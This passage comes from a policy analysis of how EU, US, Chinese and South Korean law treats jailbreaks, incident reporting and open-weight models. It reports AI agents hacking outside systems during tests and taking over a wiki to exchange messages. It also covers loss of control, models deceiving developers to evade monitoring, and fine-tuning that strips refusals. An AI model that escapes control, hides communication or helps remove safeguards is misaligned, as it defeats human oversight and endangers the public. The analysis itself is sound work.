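In the last case, a user gets around an image generator's safeguards, makes realistic sexual images of a colleague and sends them to people at work. This is a serious wrong, but the provider may not have to report it. The Code's 15-day category includes mental harm, which under the draft guidance includes a serious psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities. If the colleague becomes that ill and the provider learns of it, the provider must report the incident within 15 days. A provider would rarely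 know about a victim's health unless the victim or the police told it.

An infringement of the colleague's fundamental rights could also require a report, but the draft guidance would limit this duty to infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". Images of one person would probably not meet that test. If the technique spread and people used it against hundreds of victims, the provider would have a much clearer duty to report, again within 15 days.

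This limit is easier to defend for minor privacy breaches than for sexual images. Article 3(49) contains no requirement of scale, and the Commission infers one from the word "serious" in "serious incident". But an infringement can be serious because of what it does to one person, so a cautious provider would report the single case too.

Many image generators fall outside this duty because their models are not classed as posing systemic risk. Their providers must still comply with the ban on systems that make such images without adequate safeguards, including its requirement to correct reported misuse.

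### How OpenAI and the Commission have applied the duty

The public disputes about Article 55(1)(c) in 2026 concerned AI agents that interfered with outside computer systems without any user jailbreaking them. The same reporting rule applies to jailbreaks, so these disputes are the best available evidence of how providers and the Commission interpret it.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. According to Foo (2026), Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three companies during tests, had both informed them "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. A private briefing isn't necessarily a formal report with the contents that Commitment 9 requires.

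In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting, If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. This is plausible because the duty depends on what damage results. If similar agents escaped from a test but somebody stopped them before they reached another company's computers, the failure of control could be just as worrying, but none of the listed harms would have occurred.

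The Hugging Face case also raised the question of whether providers must report incidents involving unreleased models. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was a research model it had never released, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55's duties apply once a model is on the market. Recital 115 supports a broader reading, since it mentions a model's development as well as its use, and Commitment 9 covers "the entire model lifecycle". The question mainly affects jailbreaks during testing, because most jailbreaks by the public involve released models.

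Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw.

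Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. Going by OpenAI's statement, the company may simply not have accepted the researchers' account. A provider could likewise dispute a jailbreak report. The Code's deadlines start only when the provider knows of its model's involvement, and a provider that disputes an outsider's evidence can say it has no reasonable suspicion of a link to any harm.

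News reports conflict over whether OpenAI reported a third incident. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. TNW reported on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. If TNW is right, OpenAI reported an event that had caused no demonstrated harm, which doesn't fit a consistently narrow reading of the duty to report.

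Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, accepts that the report exists but argues that the wiki incident did not obviously meet the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). He suggests that the Code makes voluntary reports easier because signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That wording does not rule out Commission action over what a report reveals.

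The Commission has been firmer about the quality of reports than about when providers must file them. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. He would not say when OpenAI's report on the wiki had arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether the company met any deadline. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Those questions suggest that the Commission lacked complete information from the reports it had received.

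### Whether providers should report more jailbreaks

According to the draft guidance, one purpose of incident reports is to warn authorities early about dangerous patterns. A duty to report only after someone has been harmed serves that purpose poorly for rare catastrophes. If someone used a universal jailbreak to help build a biological weapon, the first reportable event could be an outbreak. The AI Office also can't warn other providers about a technique that might work on their models unless someone tells it about the technique.

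EU law already has a broader reporting rule for cybersecurity. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in essential and other important sectors to report incidents that have caused or are capable of causing severe operational disruption. A similar rule for AI models would cover some jailbreaks that nobody has used yet.

The Commission argues for a narrow duty because authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that required no action. This is a good reason not to require reports of every successful jailbreak. Under such a requirement, Franco's tests of three Claude models would have produced hundreds of reports, many about insults or copyright. But a higher threshold would remove most of them. In the bounties that Cunningham and colleagues ran on four classifier systems, people made nearly 1.7 million attack attempts and found 21 high-risk weaknesses, few enough for an office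 that supervises the world's most capable models to review.

The danger of leaks is harder to dismiss. A report on an accident can help other companies avoid it, but a report on an attack can also teach people how to carry it out. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the related argument that the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents lacks information needed for handling cybersecurity problems, which could discourage security specialists from adopting it.

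The AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, but each additional office that holds a working jailbreak is another place it could be stolen from. The Code allows signatories to redact their reports only as far as other EU laws require. It doesn't expressly let them omit a prompt for being dangerous, though they may adjust the level of detail to the severity of the incident.

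A report can be a useful warning without including the jailbreak prompt. The provider could state which model the jailbreak affects, what kind of harm it makes possible, whether it is public and when a fix will be ready. Until then, it could keep the exact wording of the prompt on its own computers, where officials could inspect it. Similarly, the Code already lets providers leave the root cause analysis out of the initial report on a serious incident.

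The best compromise would probably be to require a short report whenever a provider confirms a universal jailbreak for one of the Code's four named risks, even if nobody has used it. There would be few such reports, and they would reveal little if stolen. Because this rule would also give providers a reason not to confirm jailbreaks that outsiders had found, the deadline should run from when the provider receives credible evidence. A revised Code could ask signatories for these reports, but Article 55(1)(c) would not require them from non-signatories unless lawmakers extended it beyond serious incidents.

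## Duties in the United States, China and South Korea

European law requires providers of the most capable models to guard against jailbreaks that create systemic risk, but they must report incidents only when serious harm results. California and New York, by contrast, mainly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them, while the US federal government asks for voluntary cooperation. China requires providers to act on individual outputs and users. South Korea requires risk management, but for a class of models so narrow that possibly none qualified when the law took effect.

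### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have regulated the largest models to prevent catastrophic harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative.

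The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The duties most relevant to jailbreaks apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

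Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies mitigations, uses outside testers, and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The law doesn't specify the mitigations, so it contains no direct duty to prevent jailbreaks or monitor users for misuse.

The indirect duty can still bind a company. If a company promises in its framework to use classifiers that block help with biological weapons, then switches them off to save money, it breaks the law. But if it had promised only refusal training, it could have run the same model without classifiers. This gives companies a reason to promise little. They must, however, publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework, so they can't materially weaken a promise without disclosing it.

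California also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results by the time they release a new frontier model. In the EU, the equivalent Model Report goes to the AI Office. Californian law therefore gives the public more information than the Code does, though it probably gives officials less, because a summary need not include attack budgets, scoring rules or sample transcripts.

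SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A developer that knows of a universal jailbreak that gets its model to help with chemical weapons therefore can't tell customers that its safeguards reliably prevent such help. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The same office sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

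### Does a jailbreak count as a critical safety incident?

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
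- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Jailbreaks don't affect a model's weights, so they can't meet the part of the definition that concerns weights. They also fit poorly under loss of control, because a jailbroken model is usually doing what its user wants. Even if a court decided that the developer had lost control, the definition would still require that someone be hurt.

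A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it.

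A jailbreak can therefore lead to a reportable catastrophe, but the human oversight requirement excludes many attacks. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, human operators picked the targets and approved the main steps. If such a campaign caused $2 billion in damage, the developer could still argue that it wasn't a reportable catastrophe because it had meaningful human oversight. If criminals used a jailbroken model to write software that locks one hospital's computers, the attack would fall outside the definition both because they ran it themselves and because the damage was too small. Under the EU's Code, the provider would have to report that attack within days.

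SB 53 excludes the risk from information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". The exclusion therefore applies if the information is in a textbook, but not if it is available only from a competitor's chatbot. Anthropic's severity scale, by contrast, also takes competitors' chatbots into account.

Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, only deception requires no victim. The definition requires the model to deceive its developer, whereas in an ordinary jailbreak the user deceives the model. A jailbreak could meet the definition if a user persuaded a model to disguise its answers so that the developer's output classifier missed them. The developer would probably argue that the user was responsible for the deception, and the text doesn't settle the point. Apart from that unusual case, a jailbreak alone is not a critical safety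 incident, however dangerous it is.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as incidents. For example, a developer that finds, on a public forum, a working jailbreak for getting nerve agent instructions doesn't have to report it within 24 hours if nobody has used it.

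SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, so a jailbreak that nobody has used could qualify. The law doesn't give this protection to outside testers, who find many of the jailbreaks. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review their reports.

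### One phrase in New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with much broader duties. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from releasing a model that created such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model's largely autonomous criminal conduct.

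The first version also addressed harm caused by someone misusing a developer's model. The developer was responsible for what another person did only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer's failure to fix a known jailbreak could well have met these conditions.

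Its definition of a "safety incident" covered more than actual harm. It included "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" and the unauthorised use of a frontier model, if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons fits this definition well, since the safeguards it defeats are technical controls and preventing such misuse is their most important purpose. The developer would have had 72 hours to report it, even if a researcher had found it in good faith and nobody had been harmed. The wording closely followed SB 1047, the bill that Newsom had vetoed.

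Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the bill and proposed replacing it almost word for word with SB 53. Legislators negotiated a few stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). On 27 March 2026, she signed the amendment that rewrote the Act, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. It no longer mentions failed controls or unauthorised use, and it drops the duty to implement appropriate safeguards.

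| Event | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| A reader tricks the bookshop's chatbot into naming the murderer | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A researcher finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, and nobody uses it | Reportable as a critical failure of controls | Not reportable |
| Criminals use a jailbroken model to write software that locks a hospital's computers | Reportable if the attack shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
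| A jailbroken model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that kills 60 people | Reportable as a critical failure of controls | Reportable as harm from a catastrophic risk |

The older definition let developers decide which failures were "critical", so Anthropic and US officials would probably have disagreed about whether Amazon's finding on Fable 5 had to be reported. But its requirement for evidence of increased risk would have excluded insults, copyright violations and spoiled novels. The definition was a reasonable attempt to provide the early warning that SB 53 and Article 55 lack.

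New York's amended law is still stricter than California's in some respects. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, and they must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) sets out these rules, which take effect in the state's General Business Law on 1 January 2027. Faster reporting helps little with jailbreaks, because the harm usually has to be catastrophic before developers must report it.

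According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the law, funded by fees on developers. The office can write rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. It might be able to use this power to require reports of universal jailbreaks without changing the definition. Developers could challenge such a rule by arguing, with good reason, that the legislature had deliberately removed that duty.

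### The federal executive order

No US federal statute gives AI developers a general duty to prevent or report jailbreaks. An older law that is not specific to AI requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they discover.

The main federal document on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for working with developers and to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

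Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can then choose together which partners get early access. The order requires confidentiality and protection of intellectual property during this period.

The order binds federal agencies, but developers may decline to take part. It expressly rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for a compulsory licence or approval before release. It also doesn't require or request any information about safeguards. The classified tests measure a model's capabilities, and a model can score the same on them with excellent classifiers or none. Government testers with early access might well try to jailbreak a model, but the order doesn't call for this, and developers don't have to report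 jailbreaks they find later.

The order sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate work on vulnerabilities in ordinary software, including those that AI models discover. The order has no equivalent channel for jailbreaks.

Its section on crime requires the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This covers attackers who jailbreak a model for that purpose, but puts no duty on the company whose model they used.

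The order's voluntary approach did not rule out binding restrictions on developers. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order's promise of no licensing didn't prevent this because the department used other legal powers.

### Attempts to override state laws

Whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain in force depends partly on Congress. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge one in court. Pillsbury (2026) reports that, after an earlier executive order on national AI policy, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. That law has little to do with jailbreaks, but a successful challenge could encourage others.

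Congress could override the state laws directly. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft that would suspend some state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

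A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also impose a duty of care on developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design those models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. If the duty of care covered foreseeable misuse, it would come closer to a requirement to prevent jailbreaks than anything in SB 53.

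The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsor's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, among the laws it would override. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the bill makes the override depend on the new federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state laws would stay displaced and developers would owe neither set of duties. Adding one sentence to the bill could fix this serious drafting problem.

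As of early December 2026, Congress was not known to have passed any of these proposals. SB 53 already allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own, provided the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. New York's office can do the same, but developers would still have to send it copies of their federal reports.

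### China: illegal output and offending users

China's main rules on chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023 and are available in English translation from AGORA. The measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They have no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a small company with a modest chatbot has the same basic duties as Alibaba. Research and internal tools that the public can't use are exempt.

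Article 14 sets separate duties for illegal content and illegal use. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. It must also correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers someone using the service for illegal activities must warn the user, restrict the account, or suspend or end the service. It must also keep the relevant records and report to the authorities.

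This duty covers far more jailbreaks than the American or European rules on incidents because it applies regardless of harm or the number of victims. A provider that finds even one illegal answer produced by a jailbreak has to report it and repair the model. The measures set no deadline in hours or days for the report. A draft from April 2023 would have given providers three months to retrain a model so that it could not produce the same content again, but the final version dropped that limit, perhaps because no provider can guarantee such a result.

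The duty begins only when a provider discovers misuse, so a provider could benefit from not looking for it. Chinese standard-setters made that harder in 2024, when they issued a technical document telling providers to screen what users type and to suspend service to anyone who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

A rule like this will also catch innocent people. With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, a customer who sends 200 harmless requests a day gets one false flag a day on average. If the flags are independent, the chance of five or more is:

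1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%

About 3,700 out of a million such customers would lose service every day without doing anything wrong. Security professionals would lose it more often because their ordinary work sets off classifiers.

The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but providers rely on it for the safety assessments they need before launching services that could influence public opinion. The standard uses fixed pass marks for refusals:

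- the service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse
- it must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer

The EU's Code has no equivalent to the limit on needless refusals. The questions a service should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't pass by refusing everything that sounds sensitive.

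The test is less informative about jailbreaks. A service could answer 25 of 500 forbidden questions and still pass. Passing also doesn't by itself show that the model would still refuse if a question were reworded a few times.

CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes the standard as covering practices such as keeping personal information out of training data in considerably more detail than an earlier draft. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

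The Chinese rules protect the state's political interests as well as people's safety. Article 1 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Digital Policy Alert) lists national security and the public interest among the measures' purposes. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The standard sorts 31 risks into five groups, the first on socialist values and none specifically on weapons or cyberattacks.

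A user who jailbreaks a chatbot into writing a satire of the Communist Party can therefore trigger the same duties as one who gets help with fraud, and the provider may have to cut off and report both users. This makes China's reporting duty a poor model as it stands, even for governments that want to hear about more jailbreaks. Requiring providers to repair and report the failures they discover would be much easier to defend if the requirement applied only to a short list of severe dangers.

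China may soon revise the system. Its economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). It is unclear from the announcement whether new legislation would replace Article 14 or add separate duties for the most capable models.

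### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32, on the safety of the largest systems, is the part that comes closest to addressing jailbreaks.

Article 32 applies to systems trained with more computation than a threshold the government sets by decree. The decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in California, and added conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights. The Act also covers foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative.

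A company in this class must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life cycle. It must also set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to AI safety incidents. It then submits the results to the science ministry.

The Act doesn't mention jailbreaks, but a risk assessment that ignored deliberate misuse would be hard to reconcile with the words "life cycle", since people misuse a model after its release. The duty to reduce risks is more direct than California's, which depends on what a company has promised. It resembles Article 55(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, but it lacks a code of practice as detailed as the EU's on how much protection is enough.

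Its reporting rule is weaker. Companies must show the ministry what they have done about safety, but Article 32 sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident. A company that discovered and fixed a universal jailbreak could wait months to report it in its next submission, or describe its procedures in general terms and leave the jailbreak out.

Around the time the Act took effect, South Korean officials said no model, domestic or foreign, met all the criteria for Article 32. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this may no longer be true. Until the ministry identifies a system that the article covers, nobody can tell how much testing or monitoring the ministry will expect.

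### The laws compared

The table compares what each law requires of providers. For the EU, it covers the duties on models with systemic risk.

| Law | Who is bound | Must they prevent jailbreaks? | Must they monitor for misuse? | What must they report? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Yes, where a jailbreak creates systemic risk | Yes under the Code; implied by Article 55 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
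| California: SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Only as their own frameworks promise | Only as their own frameworks promise | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York: RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Only as their own frameworks promise | Only as their own frameworks promise | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
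| US federal: Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers may take part | No | No | Nothing | No deadline |
| China: Interim Measures | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Yes, where the output would be illegal | In practice, through technical standards | Illegal content and illegal use that they discover | No fixed deadline |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Operators of systems above 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Yes, as part of reducing risks | Yes, for safety incidents | Results of their safety work | No fixed deadline for incidents |

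## Open-weight models and companies that build on others' models

Most of the safeguards the Code of Practice describes, including classifiers, logs and account bans, work only while the provider runs the model. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a repaired version but can't make anyone stop using the old one.

### What survives a download

Suppose the bookshop publishes the weights of its chatbot, and a reader runs a copy at home without the classifier that might have stopped the librarian sketch. The model still tends to refuse because the bookshop trained it to, and it can't reveal an ending it never learned.

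Fine-tuning can undo both refusal training and the filtering of harmful material from training data, but undoing the filtering takes much more work. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, so a little further training can make it answer again. If the developer removed the harmful material before training the model, anyone fine-tuning it has to find that material and train the model on it.

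Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models by removing material related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, and they resisted all but one of the attacks better than the alternatives did. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text also left this protection intact, but it weakened safeguards added after the main training. Companies that adapt a model to their own business can therefore damage its refusals by accident.

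*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strictly filtering data before the main training as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. Undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added later. The paper's own experiments excluded viral proteins from the training data of biological models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters (weights). The models became worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, so filtering can be fairly selective.

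The paper still calls the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem, and a rough calculation shows why. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 300 million tokens, that gives:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

One high-end AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish in about nine hours. Larger models need more computation, but a capable attacker would probably have more trouble finding the missing material. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from putting that material in a prompt.

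### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI applied data filtering to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and released as open weights in November. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

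The company then measured how often several models could write a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
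| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

The modest effect is consistent with the research on biology. Facts about a pathogen are fairly easy to leave out of the training data, whereas hacking draws on the general programming skill that Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering came after the original training. *Deep Ignorance* found that the effect of filtering was durable when it was done from the start, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost ability.

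Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). By its own figures, it met that aim because DeepSeek's open model scored higher. It also argued that open weights help more organisations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that rarely get attention.

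Under Moonshot's aim, open models can still follow closed ones after a few months. In July, British and US government testers found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). By December, the British institute rated its successor, K3.1 Pro, much higher. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar results for the two models on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks for testers to attack. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, while anyone can download K3.1 Pro.

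The institute estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. It warned that the open-weight models' growing skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Classifiers on a hosted model therefore give defenders some months to repair their systems. After that, attackers may be able to use an open-weight model instead of jailbreaking the hosted one.

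### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of the basic duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the conditions strictly. The licence must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and can't charge for access.

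Many open-weight models don't meet these conditions. A licence that allows only research, or that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, doesn't qualify. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Kimi K3's weights came with a restrictive licence. Developers may still include proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to the public.

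A developer that qualifies for the exemption doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need a representative there. It must still meet the copyright duties. The exemption makes little difference to jailbreaks, because Article 53 doesn't require anyone to prevent them. The duty to explain a model's limitations also partly remains, since a developer must publish them to qualify.

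The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, and Article 55 has no exception for open-source models. A developer can't get a model out of the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with good mitigations still poses risks that its provider must keep assessing and reducing. A company in Moonshot's position could therefore cite data filtering as a way of meeting Article 55, but not as a reason that Article 55 doesn't apply.

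### Does an open release excuse weaker safeguards?

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust against attack, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The text supports two opposite readings of this phrase.

On the lenient reading, the Code requires only what a provider can do given how it releases the model. An open-weight developer can't filter requests on strangers' computers, so it would meet the measure by training the model to refuse, cleaning the data and perhaps offering a classifier for others to install. Without such an allowance, the Code might rule out open releases of the most capable models, though it contains no explicit ban on them. The ban on systems that make sexual images without consent includes a similar allowance for open-source releases.

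On the cautious reading, a developer that will lose control of its model has to be surer of the model's safety beforehand. Several other parts of the Code support this:

- Measure 5.1 names fine-tuning attacks alongside jailbreaking as something safeguards must withstand.
- Appendix 1.3.3 lists release strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as possible sources of systemic risk.
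- One example of a safeguard is to hold back the weights at first and widen access gradually.
- Measure 4.2 forbids a release unless the provider has judged the risks acceptable.

The cautious reading fits the text better because Commitment 5 requires safeguards to keep risk at an acceptable level, and even the best available safeguard may not do that. If a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon and a day of fine-tuning would remove its refusals, the developer should keep the weights private. If the model lacks the dangerous ability, the developer can publish the weights with hardly any safeguards.

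The cautious reading also affects testing. The provider of a hosted model can respond to a new attack by retraining a classifier, or by withdrawing the model if that fails. An open-weight developer can't fix or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so its safety margin has to cover attacks not yet known at release.

Some models fall in between, with abilities that are dangerous but already available elsewhere. Moonshot could argue that K3.1 Pro added little risk because DeepSeek's model was already public. The Code lets providers consider what other models on the market can do, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give this. If every developer justified its release by pointing to the previous one, open models could become steadily more dangerous without any single release looking unacceptable.

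### When a modified model has a new provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

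If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. A company that exceeds the limit with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and takes on all the duties in Article 55. With any other model, its duties cover only the modification.

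The Commission acknowledges that few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training computation. Computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a company modifying a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have to train it on about 3.3 trillion more to reach that limit. Hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance*, would use about 0.003% of the original computation. Someone who removes a model's refusals and republishes the model would therefore fall far below the limit.

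The AI Office could still argue that such a person is a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and removing safeguards can significantly change systemic risk. The argument is reasonable but untested, and it would help little against an anonymous uploader.

The Commission justifies the limit partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals. That is another reason to prefer the cautious reading of Measure 5.1.

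### What downstream companies owe

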